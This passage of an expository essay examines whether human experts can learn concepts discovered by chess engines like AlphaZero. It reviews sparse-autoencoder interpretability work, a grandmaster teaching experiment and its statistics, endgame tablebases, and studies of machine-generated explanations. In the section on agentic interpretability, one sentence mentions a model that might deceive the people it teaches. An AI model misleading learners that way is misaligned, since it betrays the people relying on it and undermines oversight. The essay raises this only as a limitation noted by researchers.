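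The difference is a reasonable guide to where to search. It doesn't mean that AlphaZero has 412 concepts that people lack.

### Searching with sparse autoencoders

Researchers have since tried to extract concepts from chess networks without comparing good and bad plans. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild latent representations from a long list of features. Only a few features may be active at once. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), which studies a network that plays the board game Othello, gives the quantity to minimise as

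‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the representation x, and the second is a penalty for using many of the features h. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the positions that activate it most strongly. *Position* (2025) recommends the technique for discovering unknown concepts because researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for.

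Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined a sparse autoencoder with Schut and colleagues' comparison of preferred and worse lines of play. The autoencoder, trained on Leela Chess Zero, separates features that the preferred and worse lines share from features that distinguish them. Some features seemed to represent the protection of pieces or a threat by a rook, while others were little more than look-up tables for particular lines.

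The most detailed study so far is *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced the layers of a recent Leela network with sparse versions that imitate each layer's calculations, which let them trace how one feature affects another. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. Without search, the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and ranked another move higher. When the researchers switched off a feature that detects White's pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6 per cent. They concluded that the network had been giving too much weight to defence.

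To check what a feature means, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for it and measured how often the two agreed. A feature for the player's own pawns matched its rule perfectly, and one for exchanging queens matched its rule in about 75 per cent of the cases in which the feature was active. Such agreement is good evidence that a feature represents a familiar concept, but this test, like a probe, can't confirm a new one, because nobody can write a rule for an idea they don't understand.

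Hand-labelling has this problem too. *Chessformer* (2026) lists features from Maia-3, a chess network that predicts human moves. One feature marks squares to which a pawn can advance to attack an enemy bishop, while another is labelled "Not interpretable". A feature like that could be noise or an idea without a name. Schut and colleagues' teachability test might help tell which, since a student can learn from examples that nobody has been able to describe.

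I know of less work of this kind on Go. A study cited by McGrath and colleagues took its concepts from written commentary on Go games, so it also started from ideas people had already put into words.

### Are concepts single directions?

Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to one direction in one layer of the network. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and that their method will miss concepts stored in another form. Linear probes have succeeded in many kinds of network, which supports the assumption, at least for known concepts.

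In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues used similar sparse vectors to look for six human themes in a large chess network that plays without search. Accuracy reached about 85 per cent in the early layers and typically fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the network's processing becomes "alien" as it gets closer to choosing a move. But the network may equally have dropped information it no longer needed, or kept it in a form that a single direction can't capture.

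They also tested the vectors on Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Vectors fitted to ordinary chess lost 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A vector for a theme such as a well-placed knight apparently also encoded where the other pieces usually stand. The same could be true of AlphaZero's concept vectors, because their prototypes all come from ordinary chess.

Poupart's results show how hard it is to find a direction that works in general. A linear probe that used the autoencoder's features to tell preferred lines from worse ones had an F1 score of about 0.58, where F1 combines false alarms and misses into one measure. Guessing would give about 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally common. The result is consistent with the work of Schut and colleagues, who fit a separate vector for each concept and don't expect any one of them to explain every good plan. But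 it makes it less surprising that so few of their vectors passed the teachability filter.

### Does one concept explain a plan?

The method also looks for one vector per plan, although a good plan may combine several ideas. If two ideas both distinguish the preferred line, minimising the vector's size favours the one that produces the larger difference in the network's numbers. That idea may not be the more important one, or the one a coach would want to teach.

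Lin and colleagues' measurements suggest that a plan usually involves many features. For each of the network's top two moves in a position, they found the 100 features that most affected the move's probability. On average, the two sets shared only about 7 per cent of their combined features. Switching from one move to the other therefore changes most of the influential features at once, and a single vector that separates the moves could mix many features together. However, these features are often much narrower than a chess concept. One might detect only a pawn, so a single concept could easily involve dozens of them.

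It isn't yet clear how such small features combine into ideas. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) leaves open whether a network's feature for a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, is more than a sum of smaller features. A slow manoeuvre across the whole board will probably be harder to isolate than a fork, which club players learn early.

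### Does a good lesson for a network suit a person?

The student in the teachability test is an earlier version of the teacher network. It is trained repeatedly on the examples to match the teacher's probabilities for every move. A person sees the moves and has to work out what the examples have in common. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that teaching a network may be inherently different from teaching people.

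The order in which a network learns things is also a poor guide to what people find difficult, as AlphaGo Zero's late mastery of ladders showed. The researchers chose positions where a strong earlier version of AlphaZero disagreed with the final one, which concentrated their search on ideas it learned late. An idea that AlphaZero learned early might still be new to people, but this method would probably miss it.

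Schut and colleagues added checks for human readers before giving any prototypes to grandmasters, who solved more of them after training. They discarded positions if self-play games didn't confirm AlphaZero's evaluation, or if the predicted result changed along the lines they planned to show. They also removed endgames that anyone could look up in a tablebase, a database of perfect play for positions with few pieces. One drawn endgame with several equally good moves still got through, so a player could give a sensible answer and be marked wrong.

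## Did the grandmasters learn the AlphaZero concepts?

The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions solved more puzzles afterwards than before. They probably learned something, but the experiment can't show whether they learned the concepts or just got used to the sort of move AlphaZero tends to play.

### The experiment

Schut and colleagues recruited players from the top 0.004 per cent of the international rankings, all with world championship titles. A chess blogger's Lichess article, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

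In the first phase, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts from AlphaZero's network. Each puzzle was a chess position whose solution was AlphaZero's move. In the second phase, the grandmasters reviewed the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred line and a few alternatives. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles, again four per concept. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first and third phases.

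Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters by example alone, because this was simple and avoided the risk that a bad description would spoil the lesson. They didn't name or explain the concepts or say which puzzles shared one, so each player had to work out the recurring ideas from 12 or 16 solved positions.

The researchers limited study time because elite players have little to spare. They suggest that players could gain deeper insights with unlimited time, and might also learn more if they could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies.

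Each grandmaster studied different concepts, 13 in all. The researchers couldn't know in advance which concepts people would be able to learn, so they tried many. But if a grandmaster made no progress on a concept, nobody can tell whether the concept was too hard or whether another player would have learned it.

### The scores

All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
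|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. The published paper prints the last grandmaster's result as 7/15 but gives the improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7/16. The one-puzzle difference barely changes the combined score.

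Grandmaster 1 accounts for 5 of the 11 extra puzzles. Without this player, the others' combined score rose from 13/40 to 19/39, or from about 33 to 49 per cent, so the improvement is smaller but doesn't depend on one person.

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's solution. They have withheld the individual answers for privacy, so nobody else can mark them by a different standard.

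### Checking the statistics

Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment. A gain seven times its standard error would be very strong evidence, but a standard error that small is inconsistent with the published counts.

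The average itself is right. The grandmasters solved 24 − 13 = 11 more puzzles, and 11/13 is 0.85. Now suppose that each concept's gain is a whole number of puzzles. The two concepts that got worse lost at least one puzzle each, so the eight that improved must have gained at least 13 between them. The gains vary least if five concepts gained two puzzles and three gained one. The squares of all 13 changes then add up to

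5 × 2² + 3 × 1² + 3 × 0² + 2 × (−1)² = 25

The variance, a measure of how much the changes differ from one another, is

s² = (25 − 11²/13) / 12 = 1.31

and the standard error is

√(1.31/13) = 0.32

Any other set of changes that fits the counts gives a larger number, so the reported 0.12 can't be reproduced from the published counts. It is close to the square of a possible standard error, so the paper may report the wrong quantity, but this is only a guess.

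With the corrected figure, the gain is at best about 2.7 standard errors (0.85/0.32). If nothing had really changed, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The result is still statistically significant by the usual 5 per cent standard, but the evidence is far weaker than the paper suggests.

Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the 13 concepts as independent. They come from only four people, and someone who was more alert during the second test would have done better on three or four concepts at once. If we count each grandmaster once, all four improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each was equally likely to get better or worse.

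Schut and colleagues conclude that people could learn most of the concepts, because scores rose on eight of the 13. But with only four puzzles per test, this is weak evidence. If the grandmasters had learned nothing and had a one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle, their scores would still have risen on about four concepts and fallen on about four. The actual result is better than that, but nobody can tell which of the eight improvements reflect learning.

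Schut and colleagues add that overthinking and uneven puzzle difficulty may have affected the scores. Either could explain why five concepts showed no improvement. But easier puzzles in the second test, or overthinking in the first, could equally explain the improvement on some of the other eight.

### Giving up the queen for a pawn's position

A grandmaster improved from 0/4 to 2/4 on a concept involving small moves that prepare surprising sacrifices. In one puzzle, White must decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, near the centre, as most strong players would. AlphaZero puts it on g5, where Black can chase it away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3 anyway.

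The extra bishop move loses no time, because Black has also spent a move on the pawn. The position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that the pawn near Black's king is one square further forward.

Whether the pawn is on h6 or h7 decides the game a few moves later. In AlphaZero's main line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players usually count a queen as nine points and a knight and a bishop as three each, so by that count White loses three points. But with the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White has the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

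Every grandmaster knows the general idea of provoking a weakness, but it is unusual to do it to make a queen sacrifice work, especially one that brings no immediate attack. After the sacrifice, White carries on developing pieces.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice next to White's own king. The grandmaster missed this too, and later called the pawn move "not natural". The two puzzles don't look much alike, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that exactly what they have in common may not be clear.

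The Lichess blogger doubts that the grandmasters lacked a concept. People often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject the move because they overlook something later in the line. A grandmaster could easily have considered the bishop move to g5 and dismissed it because they didn't see that White can give up the queen. On this view, AlphaZero found the move because it calculates better.

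This is a good objection to calling the idea new, but a weaker one to the claim that the grandmasters learned something. Studying a dozen or so solutions can't have made them much faster at calculating, but it could have taught them which lines were worth calculating. Knowing when to consider a queen sacrifice is useful in itself.

### Other reasons the scores could have risen

The experiment's biggest gap is the lack of a control group. Nobody took both tests without studying AlphaZero's solutions in between, or studied unrelated solutions instead. The four grandmasters may have improved partly because the first test gave them practice on the same kind of puzzle.

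The grandmasters may also have learned to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues had picked positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the natural move was often wrong. A player who noticed only this would do better on the second test without learning the concepts.

The researchers raise this possibility themselves and accept that they don't know how much it affected the results. They argue that elite players, who routinely search for unusual ideas, are harder to influence in this way than weaker players. That is reasonable, but the grandmasters solved only a quarter of the puzzles at first, so they still had plenty of room to become more adventurous.

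In their tests on neural networks, training on random AlphaZero positions also helped with the concept puzzles, though less than training on the concept positions. If grandmasters are similar, some of their 22-point improvement would have come from studying any AlphaZero positions.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, although at least one puzzle, a drawn endgame, had several equally good moves. A player could therefore score higher without playing any better, by learning which of several equally good moves AlphaZero tends to choose.

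With only four puzzles per concept in each test, one set could easily be harder than the other. But the researchers assigned puzzles at random, so these differences should mostly cancel out over the about 50 puzzles in each test, and the standard error of 0.32 already allows for this kind of chance variation.

Nobody tested the grandmasters again weeks later, or checked whether they used the ideas in their own games. A player solving a puzzle knows there is something to find. In a real game, most positions don't call for a queen sacrifice, and the player has limited time to notice the one that does.

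Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that a larger study is needed to draw statistical conclusions. They are more confident in the abstract, where they describe the experiment as "showing that machine-guided discovery and teaching is possible at the highest human level".

### A better experiment

A better experiment would separate learning the concepts from getting used to AlphaZero. It could test every player on 12 concepts but teach each player only six, with half the players studying one set and half the other. Players who had only learned to try odd moves would improve on all 12, while players who had learned the concepts would improve more on the six they had studied.

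Researchers should mark answers by their quality. They could grade each move by how much it lowers the chance of winning, or use only puzzles with one good solution, as *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) did in a chess-teaching experiment. That study taught only forks and pins, basic tactics that every grandmaster already knows.

The tests should also include positions where the concept seems to apply but doesn't. One example is the bishop puzzle with the pawn on h7, where the same queen sacrifice loses. A player who gives up the queen in both positions has learned to favor sacrifices but hasn't learned when this one works. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, used near misses like this to test language models' explanations of chess moves. They also had 15 titled players compare explanations, but didn't test whether reading them improved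 anyone's play.

The number of players needed depends on how much of the original gain would have happened anyway. In a simple comparison of two groups, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent level, each group has to attempt about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

puzzles, where p and q are the two groups' success rates. Suppose that players who study the concepts solve 47 per cent of the new puzzles. If players who study something else stay at 25 per cent, n is 71, or six players per group with 12 puzzles each. If they reach 36 per cent through practice alone, n is 311, or 26 players per group. Both figures would have to be somewhat higher if some players are much better at these puzzles than others.

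Finding 52 elite grandmasters would be hard. Weaker masters are easier to recruit, but Schut and colleagues suspected that only players at the frontier of human knowledge could learn these ideas, and that others might need different teaching.

A later test would be much easier to add. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) had a control group and tested people again 24 to 36 hours after teaching them how a robot chooses its actions. Of 39 participants, 30 came back. On the second test, the groups didn't differ significantly in how many of the best answers they gave, but with so few people the study could have missed a real difference.

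Nobody appears to have published a replication with chess experts. The closest controlled experiment used a much simpler task. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,155 people to collect points by choosing a path through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards later. People tend to avoid such losses, but a learning program found the strategy within minutes.

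The researchers randomly assigned participants to 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Later players chose a player from the previous generation, watched and copied that player's moves, and then solved new networks. Of the 600 people in the groups without machines, only one discovered the strategy. In nine of the 15 groups with machines, people were still using it in the last generation, four generations after the machines played.

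This experiment is much better evidence that people can learn from a machine's example, because it has a control group, new problems and a score that doesn't depend on agreeing with the machine. Between 30 and 50 per cent of later players in the groups with machines also described the strategy in writing. But the strategy fits in one sentence, and the reason it works is obvious once someone has seen it work. The chess concepts are much harder to recognise, and nobody has managed to put them into a sentence that a grandmaster could use.

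Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they gave the grandmasters, so other researchers could repeat the chess experiment without access to AlphaZero. They could also create new puzzles, starting from the code Poupart released for finding concepts in the open-source Leela Chess Zero.

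## Do explanations teach people more than examples do?

Explanations can teach people more than examples do, but mostly when they are short and save the learner some work. In one experiment, people got worse at part of a simple game after a program explained its strategy to them. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles saw examples without explanations, so nobody knows whether explanations would have helped them. Chess players had faced a similar problem since the 1980s, when they began studying computer databases that contained perfect endgame play but no explanations.

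### Perfect play without reasons

A tablebase lists every position that can arise with a given set of pieces, together with the result of perfect play and usually the number of moves it takes. Programs compute tablebases backwards. They start with all the checkmates, then find the positions where White can checkmate on the next move, then those where every move by Black leads to one of these, and so on.

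Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and it is Black's move. Black's king can move only to b8 or d8, and White's queen then gives checkmate on b7 or d7. The program has already marked both resulting positions as wins for White, so it marks this one as lost for Black. Any position from which White can reach this one in a single move is then a win for White in two. When the program can find no more wins or losses, the remaining positions are draws.

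A king and queen against a king can be arranged in about 40,000 positions. Each extra piece multiplies the total by about 60, and the seven-piece tablebases that programmers finished in 2018 cover roughly 424 trillion positions.

A player can look up the best move in any position in a tablebase and see exactly how a mistake loses. The tablebase is an excellent source of examples, but it contains no plans or principles, and some of its wins take more than 500 moves.

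### Learning from a tablebase

In the 1980s, John Roycroft tried to learn how to win with two bishops against a knight, an ending the computer scientist Ken Thompson had fully computed. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, call Roycroft the world's foremost endgame scholar. When researchers later tested him, he had achieved "at least partial mastery" but had not mastered the whole ending.

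Michie and Hayes-Michie then chose a harder ending, a queen against two bishops, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to use their comments publicly. The researchers thought the complexity had put the grandmasters off, though some of the other ten may have been busy.

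The English grandmaster John Nunn had more success. Nunn (1993) lists several ways to use tablebases, including correcting older endgame theory and finding rules that apply widely but not always. A researcher can also reduce a simple position to something a person might memorise. Nunn paid special attention to mutual zugzwangs, positions in which either side would rather pass than move.

Nunn's books turned this work into lessons. According to Haworth's 2002 review of *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*, Nunn chose instructive games and positions, checked them against perfect information and added commentary where he could work out what the moves were for. He marked by hand each move that was the only one to win, and made very few errors.

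The second edition added 62 pages on endings with six pieces. Haworth found that these endings still had themes a person could understand, but increasingly resembled a maze. In one position, a queen and knight beat two rooks on move 122, and Haworth jokingly suggests that a human reader probably couldn't come close to solving it.

Nobody appears to have measured whether Nunn's readers play these endings better, or whether they would have learned as much from the same positions without his commentary.

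### The human window

Players win with a king and queen by learning a few rules of thumb, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board and bringing up their own king, and then looking only a move or two ahead. In theory, a beginner could instead memorise the right move in 40,000 positions, or learn only the rules of chess and calculate every line to checkmate, which can be ten moves away. Nobody can remember that many positions or calculate that much during a game.

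Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI research, called this middle ground the human window, the subject of his *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1982). According to *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023), he based the idea on the brain's biological limits on storage and computation. A tablebase is outside the window because it needs too much memory, and a chess engine because it needs too much calculation.

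Some endings, such as queen against two bishops, may have no strategy inside the window, meaning no set of rules that is short enough to remember and good enough to win with. Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that programs could invent concepts for such endings and teach them to experts, much as Schut and colleagues tried to do with AlphaZero more than 30 years later.

A machine's rules can also be too complicated to help. Early learning programs summarised endgame positions as decision trees, which classify positions through a series of yes-or-no questions. But chess experts struggled to understand the trees, according to *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020).

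Michie and Hayes-Michie argued that experts can't state most of the rules they use, and that experts train apprentices mainly with a carefully ordered series of examples.

### Three criteria for machine learning

In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for learning programs, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe as follows:

- A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data.
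- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than they would have after studying the data alone.

AlphaZero plays very well, but it is a weak learner in this sense because its knowledge consists of millions of numbers. The experiment with the four grandmasters couldn't have shown it to be ultra-strong, because no comparison group studied positions on its own.

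The last criterion sets a high standard because people learn a lot from examples without any help. Ai and colleagues write the effect of an explanation as

E = C(explained) − C(unaided)

where C is a group's average accuracy on new problems. If people who studied examples alone get 60 per cent right, and people who also read an explanation get 70, the effect is +10 percentage points. If the second group gets 50, the effect is −10 and the explanation is harmful. A reader can find an explanation clear, accurate and interesting and still be worse off by this measure. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the criterion for AI systems that make scientific discoveries, because it turns the quality of an explanation into something researchers can measure.

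### A rule that people could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues were the first to show a program that met the ultra-strong criterion. They used inductive logic programming, in which a program learns short logical rules from examples. They measured understanding with a test modeled on school reading tests. People studied a rule briefly and then answered questions about new cases.

Under one of their rules, X is related to Y by p if X is related by p1 to some Z, and Z is related by p1 to Y. The relation p1 holds between a parent and their child. So p means "grandparent", and it holds between John and Harry if John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother.

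In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that understanding depended on how complex the rules were and on whether the symbols had meaningful names. Anyone who saw "parent" in place of p1, for example, would probably understand the rule immediately.

In the second experiment, participants failed to learn a relation from examples. But when shown the definition that a program called Metagol had learned from examples, people applied it correctly. This means people can easily use some ideas that they struggle to find themselves, once someone states them.

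This is the best evidence that an explanation can teach something examples don't, but it involved a relation that can be defined in a few lines of logic. Nobody has found a definition like that for AlphaZero's chess concepts.

### Help and harm in a simple game

Ai and colleagues next tested explanations of strategy. They began with noughts and crosses, recruiting London undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers. No group showed a consistent effect. The adults already knew the game too well, and the researchers thought the children had received more information than they could handle.

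They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each winning set corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses, but most people don't notice. A program learned how the first player can force a win in one, two or three moves. Its rules refer to pairs, where a player holds two territories of a winning set and the third is empty.

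Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine more and then answered rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, everyone chose between two moves and found out which was correct. Half also saw text and pictures explaining why the correct move worked and the other didn't. The main analysis covered 58 online workers with middling scores on the first 15 questions, 29 in each group.

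| Win in | The program's rule, in words | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One move | Make a move that wins | No clear difference |
| Two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Helped (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Make one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, and then win in two moves | Harmed (p = 0.005) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. When there are three types of question, researchers often require p to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, because a chance result is more likely across three tests than in one. Of the harm and the benefit, only the harm meets this stricter threshold. A second experiment with students found no significant effect, but the analysis included only nine people, only two of whom had trained without explanations.

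Few people could describe the two-move strategy, even after reading about it. Only two of 37 written answers from online workers who had seen the explanations met the researchers' standard for a good description. Nobody in any group gave a good description of the three-move strategy.

### When should an explanation help?

Ai and colleagues proposed two conditions that together make up what they call a cognitive window. Michie had a similar idea, but Ai and colleagues tried to quantify it.

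The first condition is that the strategy has to be simple enough to learn. They assumed that a learner searches through possible rules, and estimated the number of possibilities as

B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of statements in the strategy, m is the number of templates for a statement, p is the number of basic ideas available and j is the largest number of conditions in a statement. For the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra statement multiplies the number of possible strategies by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are about a thousand possible strategies with two statements, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven, which is the number of statements in the three-move strategy.

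The second condition is that using the strategy must take less mental effort than solving the problem from the basic rules. The one-move rule, "make a move that wins", fails because people were already doing that. The two-move rule passes because counting pairs is easier than imagining the opponent's replies.

The researchers think the three-move explanation did harm because people remembered only part of it. That seems plausible, since following half of a strategy could easily be worse than using common sense. But they used answers from the same experiment to estimate how much people could learn (two statements for online workers and four for students), so the window fits these results but hasn't yet predicted new ones. The three types of question also differed in difficulty, so something other than the rule's length could explain the pattern.

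If these conditions are correct, explaining chess concepts may not work well. A full account of the bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice would need many more than seven statements. But a grandmaster already has names for much of its content, and a familiar idea such as "exposed king" might count as just one statement.

### Explanations from language models

Human experts wrote or adapted the explanations in these early experiments, and this takes a lot of work for each new subject. Language models could write far more of them, but the first careful test was a disappointment. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to find a broken component in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. If a fraction q of the suspects is in the smaller of the two groups that a test separates, the test provides

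H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit. A test that singles out one of them gives only 0.54.

One group learned from examples alone, another also read short explanations by experts, and a third read explanations by language models. Everyone then answered five questions about circuits, five about finding a blockage in water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three, so the last ten questions tested whether people could transfer what they had learned.

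The language models' explanations gave people no advantage over examples alone. The experts' explanations helped only people who started with better scores. The researchers describe these results as exploratory, and a benefit found in only one subgroup is more likely to be due to chance than one found across all participants.

Before the trial, three language models graded the candidate explanations. They rated the machine-written explanations as more accessible and educational than the short templates that had taught people successfully in earlier studies. They also gave high marks to some explanations that made the critical error of ignoring how the circuit was wired, and human experts had to remove these.

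The models that wrote the explanations are now old, and current ones might do better. But better-written explanations would still be hard to grade, because an explanation can impress a reader without teaching anything. The same problem affects commentary on engine play. Press and Golubev had titled players compare such explanations, but a player may prefer a detailed commentary and still learn more from a single sentence.

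Another way to keep explanations short is to build on what people already know. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) explained one AI system and then described how a related system differed. For example, body mass index affects the predicted risks of heart disease and diabetes equally, but chest pain matters more for heart disease. People who learned the differences understood the second system better than people who learned each system separately, but they found learning this way more mentally demanding. The studies tested whether people could follow the AI's decisions, not whether they made better decisions of their own.

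### Putting experts' habits into words

Language models have done better at explaining what human experts do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studied how maths tutors reply when a child makes a mistake. Good tutors often can't say how they do it. The researchers gave GPT-4o a set of conversations that included replies by experts and novices, and asked it to write down the steps the experts seemed to follow.

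They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths and showed them all the same three examples of expert replies. Some also received steps that GPT-4o had written, with or without seeing the conversations, and some received steps that expert tutors had described in interviews. Another group received no steps, so this group's results show what people can learn from examples alone. Each person replied to five new mistakes, and the final analysis included between 85 and 99 people per group.

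Novices who read the steps drawn from the conversations came closer to the experts' scores than novices who read the experts' own account. This suggests that a model can sometimes extract a teachable rule from behaviour that the expert can't describe. The same approach might help explain a chess engine's moves.

The comparison with examples alone is less reliable. The researchers recruited about 100 people per group and removed those who failed a question about the steps they had read. The groups given steps lost between 6 and 15 people each, while the group without steps lost one. Removing careless readers mostly from the groups given steps makes the steps look more helpful than they are.

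GPT-4o also scored the replies for usefulness, care and sounding human, so the scores may have been biased towards replies that followed its own advice. Experienced tutors rated a sample to check the scores. Nobody measured whether the children would have learned more maths. The knowledge came from people, so a model trained on a lot of writing about teaching could identify it. AlphaZero's ideas might be much harder for a language model to put into words.

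### Methods that nobody has tested on learners

Some newer methods exist only as prototypes or proposals. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade et al., 2024) describes chess engines built to play in teams with weaker partners. In one version of the game, a coin toss before each of the team's moves decides whether the engine or its partner chooses it, so a strong move helps little if the partner can't follow it up. The new engines did better in these teams than a standard engine that was stronger in ordinary chess. Their partners were also programs, so the study didn't test whether people can learn from the new engines' moves. A coach might still prefer these moves to a standard engine's first choice, since a student is more likely to understand the plan behind them.

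Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in 2025 that people and machines should share new words for ideas that human language doesn't cover. They taught a language model to respond to new words for controlling the length and variety of its answers, but didn't test whether a new word helps a person learn an unfamiliar concept. Meaningful names mattered in experiments by Muggleton and colleagues, but those names referred to things people already knew. A new word for AlphaZero's queen retreat would make the idea easier to discuss, but students would still need examples to learn what it meant.

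Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest having the model itself do the teaching, which they call agentic interpretability. The model would talk with a person, work out what they already understand and adjust its explanations. This could help in cases like the circuit experiment, where the same explanation helped some learners but not others. They acknowledge that this approach is a poor safeguard against a model that might deceive people, because such a model could also mislead the person it was teaching.

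Ai and colleagues had already sketched a simple way to fit explanations to a player's mistakes. One participant in the Island Game overlooked an immediate win. From that single move, a program inferred that the player might have been following a rule to stop the opponent from taking a whole island. A tutor who knew this could explain that mistake instead of repeating the whole strategy, but the researchers left testing that idea for later.

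## What limits how much an expert can absorb?

Experts can probably keep learning new patterns as long as they have time to study. But they will never calculate like an engine, and what they already know can stop them from using a new idea. Even a tutor who fits every explanation to the student works within these limits.

### What a chess master remembers

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested the memory of a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. In others, the pieces were on random squares.

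On the real positions, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four. On the random boards, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage disappeared, so it evidently didn't come from a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that strong players remember familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and recognise each group as a single item.

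The study had only three players, but its results agreed with earlier work by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon later tested 20 players and found that masters do have a small advantage on random boards. This still fits the theory, because someone who knows a huge number of small patterns will occasionally find one on a random board.

Chase and Simon worked out where one chunk ended and the next began by timing the pauses between pieces. In a separate task, players copied a position that stayed in view, glancing back at it as often as they liked. They seldom took more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance. These pieces were usually related, for example because one defended another or because they were neighbouring pawns of the same colour. Pieces placed on either side of a new glance were related only about as often as by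 chance.

When players rebuilt positions from memory, a pause of more than two seconds marked the same kind of break, so the researchers counted the pieces placed between such pauses as one chunk. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, the usual arrangements around a castled king, or clusters of pieces of one colour.

The master's chunks were larger than the beginner's, as expected, but the master also recalled more of them, about eight per position compared with five. If everyone can hold the same number of items in mind, the numbers should have been about equal. Gobet and Simon attribute the difference to how players handled the pieces. Nobody can hold more than about half a dozen chess pieces in the hand, so players had to pause in the middle of a large chunk to pick up more, and one chunk could be counted as two. When players used a computer mouse instead, the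 masters' chunks were larger than before, and players at every level usually recalled only three or four chunks.

### How many patterns does a master know?

Gobet recounts in *Chunks* how Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used computer simulations and extrapolation to estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. A college-educated person knows roughly that many words.

Another psychologist, Dennis Holding, thought the estimate was much too high. If players use the same chunk for White and Black, the number falls by half, and it falls further if they use the same chunk for a pattern anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon tested this in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* (1996) by showing players mirror images of real positions. A mirror image keeps every attack and defence but moves the pieces to different squares. Players remembered these positions less well, which suggests that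 they store a pattern together with its place on the board.

A coach may see a plan that works on either side of the board as one idea, but a student may have to learn its patterns separately for each side, which makes an engine's ideas harder to learn.

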